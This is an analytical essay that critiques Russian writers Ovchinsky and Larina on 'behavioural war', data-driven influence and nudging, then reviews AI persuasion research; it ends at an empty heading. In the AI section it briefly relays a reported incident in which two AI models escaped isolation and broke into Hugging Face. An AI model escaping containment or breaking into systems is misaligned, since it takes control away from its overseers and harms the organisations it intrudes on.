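# Vladimir Ovchinsky and Elena Larina on Cognitive and Information Warfare with AI

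## The two authors, their writings and the terms they use

Vladimir Ovchinsky, a Russian criminologist and retired police general, and Elena Larina, a Moscow company director, have written together about data, artificial intelligence and social media as weapons in the conflict between great powers. Their main idea is that a state with enough records of how people behave can steer another country's population without it noticing. They hold that the United States is building the means to do this and regards Russia as its chief enemy. Much of their evidence comes from American and British material, such as strategy documents, speeches by US defence secretaries and books on behavioural economics.

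The subject is older than Ovchinsky and Larina's work. The physicist Thomas Rona coined the term "information war" in the mid-1970s, according to the Russian book chapter *Войны XXI века, или Новые подходы к старой проблеме* ("Wars of the 21st Century, or New Approaches to an Old Problem"). Rona argued that information is the weakest link of any army. Later writers saw the public, rather than the army, as the target. In the past decade many of them, in both Russia and the West, have adopted the term "cognitive warfare", often to describe what the other side does.

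### The authors and where they publish

Ovchinsky came to this field from the study of crime. In *Владимир Овчинский*, the author profile he opened on the Russian news site Osobaya Bukva in May 2011, he describes himself as a criminologist and vice-president of the Union of Criminalists and Criminologists. His bylines there also identify him as a retired major general of the interior ministry. Five commentaries from the winter of 2011–12 cover the ministry's crime forecast, official claims of success against militants in the North Caucasus, attacks on police officers, a proposal to prosecute children from the age of twelve, and the police siege in which the Toulouse gunman Mohammed Merah died.

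The byline of their joint 2015 article, *Новая военная стратегия США и поведенческие войны* ("The New US Military Strategy and Behavioural Wars"), identifies Ovchinsky as a doctor of law and adviser to the minister of internal affairs, and Larina as general director of the company Personalinvest. Ovchinsky's post does not make the article ministry policy, and the two write of "our opinion" and "some suppositions". Nor do their posts lend weight to their claims about supercomputers, neural computing and the psychology of habit, which are only as reliable as the article's sources.

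The article appeared in the yearbook of the Institute for International Studies at MGIMO, the Russian foreign ministry's university, a publication for scholars and diplomats. Its reference list includes a book that Larina and Ovchinsky edited the same year, *Мировойна: все против всех* ("World-War: All Against All"), subtitled "The Newest Concepts of Anglo-Saxon Military Thought". The title is a pun on *mir*, which means both "world" and "peace", and *voina*, which means "war", so the compound can suggest a world at war or a peace that has become war. In the article they use it as a theoretical term, writing that the United States is leading the world into a permanent state of "мировойна" or, with the halves reversed, "войномир".

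Larina and Ovchinsky also use the book as a source in the article. When they quote the US National Security Strategy of 2015 or refer to the US Army's operating concept for 2020–2040, their footnotes cite this collection instead of the American documents. The collection probably reprints the documents in Russian, but anyone who wants to check a quotation has to start with a volume that Larina and Ovchinsky selected and edited themselves.

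Ovchinsky's recent columns, which he signs alone, run in *Zavtra* ("Tomorrow"), a nationalist newspaper that the novelist Alexander Prokhanov founded in 1993. Prokhanov's own writing gives a fair idea of its readers. In *Вернуть будущее* ("Bring Back the Future"), Prokhanov (2026) remembers August 1991, when the Soviet state was falling apart, as a cosmic catastrophe that robbed Russians of their future. He writes that America and China now own that future, and he counts the war in Ukraine, the arrests of high-placed thieves and saboteurs, and the new history textbooks as parts of one struggle to win it back. People who enjoy this column hardly need persuading that the West is hostile, but a writer like Ovchinsky can offer them detail.

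Ovchinsky often takes his detail from Western journalists. Ovchinsky (2026), in *О новой книге Фрэнсиса Фукуямы* ("On Francis Fukuyama's New Book"), retold an interview that Jonathan Freedland had published in the *Guardian* two days earlier. Ten days later, Ovchinsky (2026), in *Спецслужбы США после 11 сентября* ("The US Secret Services after September 11"), did the same with a report from the American site Nextgov/FCW. He credited the site in one sentence, then narrated the report scene by scene, from the intelligence officer Michael Morell at the window of Air Force One to analysts weeping in the corridors of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. A hurried reader could easily mistake the narrative for Ovchinsky's own research.

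Writing in his own voice the same month, Ovchinsky (2026) complained in *25 лет трагедии 11 сентября* ("25 Years since the Tragedy of September 11") that nobody in the United States wants to tell the truth about the attacks. He called it the main mystery whether religious terrorists under Osama bin Laden carried them out or whether there was a plot inside the country. There is no such mystery, since bin Laden claimed responsibility on video in 2004 and the official American commission reconstructed the hijackers' preparations in detail. The American report that Ovchinsky relayed that month treats the attacks as terrorism throughout. A passage he takes from a Western reporter may therefore be sound even if his framing is not, and the passage should be attributed to the reporter and the framing to him. Larina did not sign these columns, so they are not evidence of her views.

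### Beliefs, reasoning and habits

Information warfare is conflict waged through what people are told, shown or prevented from knowing. Cognitive warfare aims at how people perceive, reason and decide. In *A Primer on Russian Cognitive Warfare*, Nataliya Bugayova and Kateryna Stepanenko (2025) of the Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, define it as warfare that influences an opponent's reasoning, decisions and finally actions, so that the attacker reaches strategic goals without fighting, or with less fighting than they would otherwise need. An influence operation is a single organised attempt, often with its source hidden, to change what a public thinks or does. A campaign of information or cognitive warfare may contain hundreds of these operations.

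Larina and Ovchinsky use their own term, behavioural warfare (*поведенческие войны*), for steering groups of people through their habits and stereotypes with the help of big data. Big data means very large collections of records that analysts search for statistical patterns rather than for facts about one named person.

An everyday example shows how these differ. A commuter buys coffee each morning from a stall to the left of a station exit. A rival stallholder spreads a rumour that the first one waters down the milk. If the commuter believes it and goes elsewhere, the rival has changed a belief. If the rumour came from a dozen online accounts posing as disappointed customers, the rival has also run a small influence operation. Now suppose the rival instead persuades the station to move its escalator exit to the right, beside the rival's stall. The commuter, half awake, buys there out of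 convenience but still thinks the old stall made better coffee. The rival has changed a habit without changing that belief. Economists call this a nudge, which changes how a choice is presented without forbidding any option or changing prices.

The cognitive version lies between the two. Here the rival posts so many contradictory reviews of every stall in the station that the commuter gives up weighing them and joins the longest queue. The Ukrainian commentator Mykhailo Basarab describes this kind of attack in 24 Kanal's *Не все так однозначно* (2026) ("It's Not All So Clear-Cut"). He says cognitive war targets how people make decisions and their ability to tell truth from lies, more than their opinions, and he thinks Russian propaganda does this through noise and overload.

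All three methods end in an action, so the action alone does not show which one was used. The defences are quite different, though. A correction may repair the false belief about the milk, but it does nothing about the escalator. The behavioural method also requires some power over the setting in which people act. The rival needed it over the station, and a government that wants to change habits abroad needs it over the settings in which foreigners act.

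### Why the pair treat behavioural war as separate

Larina and Ovchinsky distinguish information war from behavioural war from the start. Their article lists seven kinds of confrontation, which they attribute to American doctrine: conventional combat, diplomatic struggle, influence on another country's domestic politics, financial and economic conflict, information war, behavioural war and technological rivalry. Near the end, they concede that the difference between information war and behavioural war is largely a matter of terminology, but then argue that it is a difference of principle.

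Ovchinsky and Larina start from the premise that human activity involves more than processing information. As proof they cite a Soviet experiment in educating deaf-blind children, which they credit to Evald Ilyenkov and other representatives of Soviet psychology. Ilyenkov was a philosopher; the psychologist Alexander Meshcheryakov led the work, at a boarding school in Zagorsk. Teachers there guided the children's hands through eating and dressing, and the children developed language from these shared actions. Ovchinsky and Larina conclude that information is only one component of behaviour, alongside handling tools, bodily reactions and other physical processes. They therefore argue that behavioural war must use all the instruments of information war as well as "physical, orientational and other technologies".

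The premise is reasonable, and the Zagorsk work supports it, but that work gives much less support to the conclusion. The children learned over years from adults who sat beside them day after day and held their hands, which is very different from controlling a foreign population remotely. Larina and Ovchinsky also name none of the physical or orientational technologies, so it is hard to say what a behavioural war would include that an information war does not.

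Larina and Ovchinsky also justify speaking of war with a definition from the report *Помни войну* ("Remember War") by V. Kovalev, S. Malkov and G. Malinetsky, which describes war as a way of conducting conflict with no limits on the scale, tools or methods of deliberate action against the participants. They write that information conflicts, behavioural wars and subversion inside another country are all wars in the full sense under this definition, although they accept that international lawyers would have work to do first. The definition can cover propaganda because it does not require violence, but the requirement that there be no limits is very strict. Most influence operations fail to meet it because the governments behind them hide their part to avoid escalation. Many ordinary wars fail too. In Korea, both sides held back weapons and spared territory that they could have attacked. Read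 literally, the definition excludes much of what Larina and Ovchinsky want to call war.

### Ilnitsky's "mental war"

Another Russian term, "mental war", often appears alongside these. Andrei Ilnitsky, an adviser to Russia's defence minister, brought it into circulation in a 2021 magazine interview, which the psychologist Ramil Garifullin quotes at length in the SecurityLab blog post *The Global Internet War for Mentality*. In Ilnitsky's account, classical war destroys the enemy's manpower and cyber war destroys the enemy's infrastructure, while mental war destroys a society's self-consciousness and changes its "civilizational" basis. He argues that an army can replace soldiers and rebuild networks, but nobody can reverse the evolution of consciousness, and the damage shows only after at least a generation, when it is too late to act.

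Mental war differs from the rest in its target and timescale. An influence operation may aim at next month's election, and behavioural war, as Larina and Ovchinsky describe it, works on habits people already have. In mental war, as Ilnitsky describes it, the attacker wants to make the next generation a different kind of people. Ilnitsky therefore proposes a sovereign internet, trained staff for information defence, a new youth policy, and a renewed dialogue with the conservative majority, which is also the government's main electorate.

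Garifullin objects that generations differ anyway. Older conservative Russians die and younger people who think differently take their place, which requires no foreign planner. He also thinks the authorities became anxious when pensioners started using social media and federal television began to lose its hold on them. His first objection is hard to answer on Ilnitsky's terms, because if the effects of a mental war appear only after a generation and look like a change of values, they look the same as ordinary generational change. Ilnitsky would need independent evidence of the attack, such as orders, budgets or personnel, and the passages that Garifullin quotes contain none.

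### From "behavioural" to "cognitive"

Larina and Ovchinsky's 2015 article uses the word "cognitive" in the phrase "cognitive computing", where it describes machines, but does not discuss cognitive war. They are vague about the origin of "behavioural war". They say it first appeared in Britain and connect it with B. F. Skinner's behaviourist psychology, but they also say that Western publications on the subject are almost impossible to find. Their source here is the Russian translation of Lauren Slater's *Opening Skinner's Box*, a popular book about famous psychological experiments, which can support a remark about Skinner but is weak evidence for the history of a military term.

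Other Russian authors brought the word "cognitive" into security writing soon afterwards. Kefeli and Yusupov (2017) edited a collective volume, *Информационно-психологическая и когнитивная безопасность* ("Information-Psychological and Cognitive Security"), for an institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences and a branch of the presidential academy of public administration. By 2023 the phrase "cognitive war" was common enough for scholars to dispute what it covers. Medushevsky (2023), in *Когнитивная война* ("Cognitive War"), asks whether it is a fundamentally new type of war or only a variety of hybrid war, which mixes informational, economic and political pressure with conventional force. Olenich and Frantsuzov (2026) used the phrase in the title of an article in a Russian humanities journal, *Философско-антропологические основания когнитивной войны* ("Philosophical and Anthropological Foundations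 of Cognitive War"). It also appears in the title of a study from NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, *Ontological Foundations of Cognitive Warfare* (Korobeynikov, Davydiuk and Mokhor, 2026).

Larina and Ovchinsky thus had a theory, and a name for it, before the current terms became established. A single article cannot prove that they did not know the phrase "cognitive warfare" in 2015, but it does show that their idea of steering people through habits did not depend on it. Applying the term to the article would blur the distinction they insist on between reasoning and habit.

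Vladimir Semyonovich Ovchinsky, Larina's co-author, is easily confused with A. S. Ovchinsky, who also writes about cognitive war. A catalogue search for "Ovchinsky" and "cognitive war" can easily return the wrong one. In *Угрозы информационной безопасности в условиях ментально-когнитивных войн* ("Threats to Information Security under Mental-Cognitive Wars"), A. S. Ovchinsky (2023) defines mental war as a fight over what people will think, above all whether they regard their country as their own. He says cognitive war concerns how they will think, which he ties to education, and a third kind, the "war of meanings", concerns what they will live for. These definitions are his alone, so they do not show when Vladimir Ovchinsky began using the term "cognitive war".

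## How habits and data are said to become a weapon

Larina and Ovchinsky present their 2015 article as an informed guess about a secret US weapon. They say the US defence secretary Ashton Carter called for a weapon that no other country could copy, then refused to tell reporters what it was. They suggest it is a system for managing the behaviour of whole populations abroad. Most of the article lists evidence that such a system is nearly finished, and only a few paragraphs near the end explain how it would work.

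### From record to trigger

Larina and Ovchinsky call the internet a huge behavioural archive because people leave traces there whenever they search, pay or travel. Machine-learning software, which works out patterns from examples, uses these traces to find which groups do what and in which circumstances. People do many things half-automatically to save effort, even when a choice seems to call for thought. An attacker can therefore trigger a habit outside the situation that formed it and use it for another purpose.

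Ovchinsky and Larina give no example, but a bank run would fit. Suppose many people in a city lost their savings when banks failed years ago, and learned to protect themselves by withdrawing cash as soon as they see a queue. Card and phone records from a later scare show which districts react fastest. An attacker who wants to damage a sound bank jams the card terminals in those districts on a Friday evening. Queues form, passers-by join them out of habit, and the bank runs short of cash.

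The psychology is partly right. Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002), in *Habits in Everyday Life*, had students note each hour what they were doing, and classed about 43% of the actions as habits, meaning they were done almost daily and usually in the same place. But when Wood, Tam and Guerrero Witt (2005), in *Changing Circumstances, Disrupting Habits*, followed students who moved to a new university, the students' habits of exercising, reading the newspaper and watching television tended to lapse unless the new surroundings resembled the old ones. Because a habit is likely to fade outside its usual situation, the attacker has to fake the old cue, as with the queue outside the bank, and that takes work at the scene.

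The argument about saving effort is weaker. People do rely on habit, but probably not to save energy. A. Kugusheva, who took up the theory in the journal Информационные войны ("Information Wars") in 2016, supports the argument with a Russian physiologist's estimate that the brain uses more than twice as much energy when it is active. Raichle and Mintun (2006), in *Brain Work and Brain Imaging*, put the increase during a mental task at often less than 5%.

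Finding a pattern is also much easier than using it. Larina and Ovchinsky quote at length from Alex Pentland, a data scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *Reinventing Society in the Wake of Big Data*, Pentland (2012) warned that very large data sets easily produce false correlations, such as a link between driving to work on Mondays and catching flu. He said that only experiments in the real world can show whether one thing causes the other. Card records may show who joined the last bank run without showing what would start the next one. A foreign government can seldom run such experiments, whereas a government can test its own citizens' responses to the tax letters and forms it sends them.

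Larina and Ovchinsky hold that all this differs in kind from information warfare because human activity goes beyond information, and they appeal to Ilyenkov and the teaching of deaf-blind children. In another printing of the article, in Информационные войны (2015), they wrongly say that this teaching experiment proved the point irrefutably. Four of the pupils graduated in psychology from Moscow State University in 1977, and Ilyenkov presented them as minds formed almost entirely through shared practical activity. Critics, including the philosopher David Dubrovsky, objected that not all of the pupils had been deaf-blind from birth. Alexander Suvorov, the best known of the four, lost his sight at about three and his hearing at about nine, when he could already speak.

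The bank queue example supports Ovchinsky and Larina's argument better. As with the coffee stall, correcting a belief may not help, because the people in the queue are following a rule to withdraw first and ask questions later.

### A yottabyte in Utah

Their most tangible evidence is the data centre that the NSA built at Bluffdale, Utah. Larina and Ovchinsky write that it can store one yottabyte, which is 1,000 zettabytes or a trillion terabytes. They put the world's yearly internet traffic at nearly one zettabyte and conclude that Utah has room for 15 years of it. At constant traffic the answer is 1,000 years. To fill a yottabyte in 15 years, starting from one zettabyte in the first year, traffic has to grow at a yearly rate g that satisfies

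((1 + g)^15 − 1) / g = 1,000

This gives a growth rate, g, of about 52% a year. They mention no growth rate. In 2015, Cisco, which makes network equipment, forecast growth of 23% a year. At that rate, the yottabyte would last about 26 years.

The yottabyte figure is a worse problem, because it is far above independent estimates of the building's capacity. The NSA keeps the real capacity secret, but in 2013 *Forbes* obtained blueprints of the building and showed them to Brewster Kahle, the engineer behind the Internet Archive. According to KSL's *NSA center may hold less data than expected, blueprints show*, Kahle saw space for 10,000 racks of 1.2 petabytes each, or about 12 exabytes in all. A yottabyte is a million exabytes, so his estimate is roughly 1/83,000 of the figure that Larina and Ovchinsky use. Paul Vixie, another internet engineer, assumed more space between racks and less data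 in each, and estimated about 3 exabytes, as Dice (2013) reported. The blog post *Capacity of the Utah Data Center* (2013) assumed fewer but denser racks and estimated 8.3 to 10 exabytes, in line with the building's power supply. The press had printed much higher numbers, and Reason's *NSA May Be Spending a Mint on a Data Storage Facility* lists "yottabytes" from *Wired* and five zettabytes from the broadcaster NPR.

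| Estimate | Capacity | World traffic it could hold, at one zettabyte a year |
|---|---|---|
| Vixie | about 3 exabytes | 1 day |
| 2013 blog post | 8.3–10 exabytes | 3–4 days |
| Kahle | 12 exabytes | 4 days |
| NPR | 5 zettabytes | 5 years |
| Larina and Ovchinsky | 1 yottabyte | 1,000 years |

The yottabyte figure may come from a Defense Department report that The Salt Lake Tribune describes. The report estimated storage needs "exceeding exabytes and possibly yottabytes", but for the whole US military network, including drone video. Larina and Ovchinsky mention none of the lower estimates, which had been public for almost two years when they submitted their article.

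At 12 exabytes, the building could still hold 44 years of American phone calls, which Kahle estimates take up 272 petabytes a year. Larina and Ovchinsky argue that the centre must exist to mine data because spying and codebreaking cannot account for a yottabyte, but an agency that collects communications in bulk could plausibly use 12 exabytes. Data mining is also ordinary intelligence work, for instance when analysts search phone records for a suspect's unknown contacts, and it does not imply a plan to steer anybody.

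### Supercomputers and research money

Larina and Ovchinsky also describe a single network that joins the supercomputers of the NSA, the Department of Energy, British intelligence and selected universities. They say it dates to 1994 and that US Cyber Command has run it since 2014. They estimate that it has half to two thirds of the combined power of the world's 500 fastest machines. In the same passage they admit that no data on the network exist and that the estimate rests on "indirect calculations", which they do not show.

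Kugusheva's figures make the claimed half of total computing power look too high. Информационные войны gives her count of 233 American machines among the top 500, or 47%. The count doesn't measure the machines' power, so it is not conclusive, but a network with half the total would probably need nearly every large American computer, including those that companies use for their own business. The closest public match is the vBNS, a fast network that the National Science Foundation opened in 1995 to link its supercomputer centres. It was not secret, and university scientists used it.

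The claim about research money is better founded. Larina and Ovchinsky say that the United States spent several hundred million dollars in four years on software for analysing very large data sets, and they cite grants from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and IARPA, its counterpart for the intelligence services. The sum is plausible, since the White House announced more than $200 million for big-data research in March 2012, and DARPA planned to spend $25 million a year on one programme. But they are wrong to treat neural networks and deep learning as methods that the state had and business largely lacked. Facebook set up its own AI laboratory in December 2013, and Google bought the deep-learning company DeepMind the next month.

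One DARPA project came fairly close to what Ovchinsky and Larina fear. In *Переход от больших массивов данных к бихевиористскому инструментарию* ("From Big Data to Behavioural Tools"), the Ukrainian communication scholar Georgy Pocheptsov (2015) describes Nexus 7, which used mixed data to try to work out which Afghan communities were loyal to the government. Its analysts included the price of exotic vegetables at local markets, because traders charge more when the road is dangerous. Pocheptsov reports that the project cost millions of dollars and did not produce the expected result, though he calls it pioneering. The Americans had troops all over the country at the time and were only trying to measure loyalty.

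### Commercial data and the "Federal Data Service"

The case is strongest on commercial data. The US consumer regulator, the FTC (2014), found that data brokers, companies that collect and resell personal information, hold billions of data elements covering nearly every US consumer. Larina and Ovchinsky name the brokers Acxiom, Experian and Epsilon, and say that Acxiom has data on 700 million people, about a tenth of humanity, with 150 characteristics recorded for each.

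The figure of 700 million comes from Acxiom itself. Senator John Rockefeller quotes the company telling investors that it had "insight into approximately 700 million customers worldwide" in the record of a 2013 hearing, the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Information Do Data Brokers Have on Consumers* (2015). The figure of 150 characteristics looks low, at least for Americans. Law Street Media reports that Acxiom holds about 1,500 pieces of data per consumer. The ACLU's *Federal Trade Commission Needs to Move Beyond Reports* puts the number at 3,000, but Law Street Media attributes that figure to a different broker. Larina and Ovchinsky also say that Acxiom's files grow by 500,000 to a million people a day, which cannot be right. Even at the lower rate, 700 million people in December 2013 would have become nearly 970 million by June 2015, when Larina and Ovchinsky still gave the total as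 700 million.

They then claim that all this ends up with the NSA, but the evidence for this is weaker. They write that a little-known body called the Federal Data Service gathers what every federal agency knows about Americans, adds records from banks, insurers and airlines, and passes everything on to the NSA. They abbreviate its name as FDS in the MGIMO yearbook and as FSD in Информационные войны. No federal agency is called the Federal Data Service. The most likely origin is the Federal Data Services Hub, which the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) built for the 2010 health-insurance reform. CMS's *Security of the Marketplace Data Services Hub* (2013) describes a routing tool that checks an applicant's income, citizenship and immigration status against databases at other agencies, such as the tax service and Homeland Security, without storing personal information.

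The hub's American opponents described it much as Ovchinsky and Larina do. One, quoted by KFF Health News, called it "the largest consolidation of personal information in the history of the republic". Reason magazine noted that CMS had filed a notice in February 2013 setting up a new system of records, which is hard to reconcile with the promise to store nothing. The privacy dispute was real, but it concerned people applying for health insurance, and none of this connects the hub to the NSA.

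Larina and Ovchinsky add that any foreign company listed in New York must give the US government its anonymised data or lose its listing. They cite no law or exchange rule, and the exchanges have no such rule. The government does obtain private data in other ways. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets it compel American providers to hand over the communications of chosen foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each. It also buys data. In a letter that Senator Ron Wyden released in January 2024, the NSA's director confirmed that the agency buys internet traffic records from commercial sellers.

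### The conferences and a shortened quotation

Larina and Ovchinsky's remaining evidence is a series of conferences over eighteen months, several of them initiated by the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems. They say the conferences brought together data scientists, advertisers, intelligence officials and people from the British and American nudge programmes. Catherine Marsh of IARPA gave a talk on big data and national security. Pentland was a regular guest, as were Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who wrote *Nudge*. Larina and Ovchinsky give no dates, conference programmes or transcripts. To show what people discussed, they quote a passage they credit to Pentland's book *Social Physics*.

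The passage follows Pentland's 2012 talk almost sentence by sentence, except at the end. In the Russian version, Pentland says that "we" will be able to predict and manage the behaviour of markets and the outbreak of revolutions. In the talk, he said that being able to predict revolutions "and even control them" was a case of Promethean fire, and that people could use big data for good or bad. He repeated the warning in Scientific American's *How Big Data Can Transform Society for the Better*. Ovchinsky and Larina leave it out, which makes him sound as if he is announcing a plan. They also leave out remarks that would have helped their case. Pentland told the same audience that someone could build "the real evil empire" out of such data, and that some people would try.

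Pocheptsov had little evidence that anyone could predict revolutions, let alone control them. He describes a study by Kalev Leetaru, who measured the tone of news coverage of the Egyptian president Hosni Mubarak. A month before Mubarak resigned in 2011, the tone had sunk to a level it had reached only twice before in thirty years, in 1991 and 2003. Mubarak survived both earlier dips, so the signal was wrong two times out of three.

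Sunstein's role was also more ordinary than Larina and Ovchinsky suggest. He was one of five publicly named members of the group that reviewed the NSA for President Obama in 2013, and the group recommended that the government stop storing Americans' phone records in bulk. In Информационные войны, Kugusheva goes further and says that the group urged wider use of nudges for American aims abroad, but none of its 46 recommendations does so. Thaler and Sunstein also ask governments to use only nudges they would be willing to defend in public, a condition that a covert weapon could not meet.

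### When silence counts as proof

The United States would have storage, computing power, research grants, commercial data and conferences for espionage, science and advertising even without a secret programme to steer foreigners, so they are weak evidence that one exists. Larina and Ovchinsky concede that the NSA files leaked by Edward Snowden contain nothing on managing group behaviour and that readers may suspect a conspiracy theory. But they suggest that the NSA used the Snowden affair as cover for the real programme.

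They treat the lack of Western publications the same way. They say the subject is missing because it is secret and embarrassing, and that critics who call it a conspiracy theory or technically impossible are following an unwritten recommendation. The yearbook presents this recommendation as "a widespread view", while Информационные войны presents it as a known fact and says it came from Washington. They offer no document or witness for either version.

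The reasoning breaks a basic rule of probability. Let H be the claim that the programme exists and S the observation that nobody publishes on it. Then

P(H) = P(H | S) × P(S) + P(H | not S) × P(not S)

The probability of H before looking is a weighted average of its probability after finding silence and its probability after finding publications, so if silence raises it, publications must lower it. A test of H therefore can't count both as evidence for it.

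There were in fact publications, including *Behavioural Conflict*, a 2011 book by Andrew Mackay, a British general who had commanded in Helmand, and Steve Tatham, a naval officer. Five months before Larina and Ovchinsky submitted their article, Pocheptsov, who already quoted them, summarised the British military's method from open sources. Officers identify the best audience, measure how open it is to influence, choose a way to reach it, and place "triggers" whose effect on behaviour they can measure. This comes close to the last step of the mechanism that Larina and Ovchinsky call taboo.

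Snowden's files did contain material on influencing groups. Ovchinsky and Larina missed it, although it was better evidence than any they used. In February 2014 *The Intercept* published slides that the Joint Threat Research Intelligence Group, a unit of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, used to teach online deception with the help of social psychology. In June 2015, two weeks after the journal received Ovchinsky and Larina's article, the site published a report in which the psychologist Mandeep Dhami advised the unit on behavioural science. The documents show a Western agency secretly using psychology against chosen people and groups, but they do not show anyone steering a whole population through its habits.

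### How strong nudges are

Britain did set up a nudge unit in 2010, and the White House followed in 2014. Larina and Ovchinsky treat the units' existence as a sign that nudging is powerful, but report no measured effect. DellaVigna and Linos (2022) measured the effect in *RCTs to Scale*, using every trial that two of the largest nudge units in the United States had run, 126 experiments with 23 million people. In a typical trial, some people received a redesigned letter or a reminder, and the rest received the usual one or none. On average, the nudge raised the share who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a sample of trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Journals tend to print the trials that worked, and small trials that seem to work often do so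 by luck.

Psychologists had the same argument about the whole literature. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022), in *The Effectiveness of Nudging*, pooled more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, enough to move the average person from the middle of the untreated group to about the 67th percentile. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No Evidence for Nudging after Adjusting for Publication Bias*, corrected the same data for missing negative results and found an effect of 0.04, enough to move that person to about the 52nd percentile. Both sides accept that effects differ greatly between kinds of nudge, so neither average is much of a guide to a particular case. The 1.4-point figure is the most reliable guide to everyday government nudges because DellaVigna and Linos also counted the failures.

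Among ten million people, even an effect of 1.4 percentage points would change what 140,000 of them do, enough to decide a close election. But most of these trials encouraged people to do things they had little reason to resist, such as get a vaccination. Getting people to act against their own interests without noticing is probably much harder.

Some nudges are far stronger. Madrian and Shea (2001) reported in *The Power of Suggestion* that when an American company began enrolling new staff in its pension plan unless they opted out, 86% of them participated, compared with 49% of staff hired the year before. The company could do this because it ran the payroll. For an attack on Russia, the nearest equivalent is the smartphone. Kugusheva writes in Информационные войны that Google and Apple have over 95% of the app market. Whoever chooses the default settings on Russian phones has some of the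 employer's power. But the companies hold that power, and neither she nor Larina and Ovchinsky cite a case in which the US government used it to change what Russians do.

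## What AI adds to propaganda and social-media manipulation

An influence operation has to choose an audience, produce content, spread it and find out whether it worked. Larina and Ovchinsky's 2015 article is mostly about choosing the audience, since a weapon that works through habits needs little writing. Generative AI, which produces text, pictures and video on request, has since made content very easy to produce.

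Ovchinsky and Larina have also written books on AI, including *Искусственный интеллект. Большие данные. Преступность* (2018) ("Artificial Intelligence. Big Data. Crime"). Ovchinsky's solo columns on AI in 2026 cover industry, China and the leaders of Silicon Valley, not bots (automated accounts) or deepfakes (AI-made recordings that imitate real people).

### Chips and runaway agents

In *Революция ИИ* ("The AI Revolution"), Ovchinsky relays a July 2026 *New York Times* survey of the data-centre boom. It includes an estimate from the research company Epoch AI that the world's data centres hold about 20 million AI chips, and a forecast that the number will double about every nine months, reaching about 200 million by the end of 2028. These figures are roughly consistent, since the 29 months from July 2026 to the end of 2028 allow just over three doublings, or about a ninefold increase.

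The 2015 article describes a secret government network, whereas the July column is about private companies such as Amazon, which supplies computing power to OpenAI and Anthropic. The state has a larger role in a September column on China, in which Ovchinsky cites Vivian Wang's report that one city gives AI firms tens of millions of dollars' worth of free computing.

Another September column, *ИИ стал умнее людей?* ("Has AI Become Smarter than People?"), comes closer to the subject of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. Ovchinsky relays a *Washington Post* report in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says the company's Astra model meets its definition of artificial general intelligence. Under a heading about how OpenAI will control such a system, Ovchinsky retells how two of its models escaped from isolation in July and broke into Hugging Face, a company that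 hosts AI software. The column's safeguard is a White House system for assessing new models before release. Brockman says officials assessed Astra and asked for no changes.

The July incident is evidence that AI agents can get out of control and break into computers. An agent with those skills could presumably also run a few hundred fake accounts, but the break-in does not show that those accounts would persuade anyone.

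### Who gets to describe the future

Ovchinsky's column of 28 October 2026, *ИИ с думой о будущем* ("AI with a Thought for the Future"), is about a different kind of influence, the predictions technology companies make about the future. It relays an essay that Linda Kinstler published in the *New York Times* two days earlier. Kinstler argues that the big technology companies are competing for the right to predict the future, even more than for customers, staff or computing power. Her examples are Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who promised a better future for everyone in an August manifesto, Sam Altman of OpenAI, who told the UN Security Council that people might either share in the future or lose control of it, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wants to delay it by a year or two. These futures range from wonderful to terrible, but AI is everywhere in all of them, and the men describing them claim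 to know more than everyone else.

Kinstler thinks they met little resistance because American politics no longer offered hopeful futures of its own. The left warned of climate disaster, the right feared demographic decline, and both Joe Biden and Donald Trump offered a return to some earlier time. She takes her main argument from the philosopher Jonathan White, who calls an open future a "democratic resource". People who fought slavery, for instance, had to believe in a freedom that looked improbable. If voters think one future is settled, they have less reason to argue over alternatives.

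Kinstler also cites a Cold War precedent. Herman Kahn developed scenario planning at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s to prepare the US Air Force for nuclear war, and in 1964 the sociologist Daniel Bell took charge of a Commission on the Year 2000. Drawing on the historian Jenny Andersson, she argues that such forecasts helped control the future as well as predict it, because they narrowed the political choices that seemed possible. This implies a political remedy. Aditi Juneja, whose organisation Democracy2076 plans how to protect democratic values over the next fifty years, describes the struggle over the future as one over who makes the decisions.

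Almost none of this is Ovchinsky's. He credits Kinstler near the top, then retells her essay so closely that he leaves in "told me" where a historian was speaking to her. He mainly adds the framing, asking in the subtitle whether the future can be handed over to Silicon Valley. That question suits *Zavtra*, but he also keeps Kinstler's description of the Soviet collapse as a moment when millions gained a new kind of freedom, which is far from how the newspaper's founder, Prokhanov, remembers it.

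Kinstler's argument gives little support to the theory of behavioural warfare. Unlike the people behind most influence operations, the executives speak publicly under their own names, mostly to promote their companies, and many of their listeners are American. Kinstler gives reasons to think that forecasts shape politics, but does not measure how many people changed their minds after hearing Altman or Zuckerberg.

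### Choosing an audience

Larina and Ovchinsky would use behavioural records to choose whom to target. A newer idea is that a chatbot could tailor its arguments to each person using what it knows about them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). In three experiments with 76,977 British adults, they had 19 language models argue for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people whom no model had tried to persuade.

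Some of the models received personal details or the participant's reasons for an opinion, but this tailoring added less than one point to the effect. In *Evaluating the Persuasive Influence of Political Microtargeting with Large Language Models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had similarly found that single messages GPT-4 tailored to the reader were no more persuasive overall than untargeted ones.

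Some evidence does suggest that tailoring arguments to the individual helps. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given facts such as its opponent's age, education and party, the odds that the opponent moved towards its position were 81% higher than against a human. Without those facts, it had no clear advantage over a human. The British experiments were far larger and covered many more issues, so the benefit of tailoring is probably small in most cases.

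These results do not affect part of Larina and Ovchinsky's claim, because choosing whom to target is different from tailoring the argument. Someone planning to start a bank run would still benefit from knowing which districts panicked last time, even if the same rumour worked equally well on everyone there.

### Producing content

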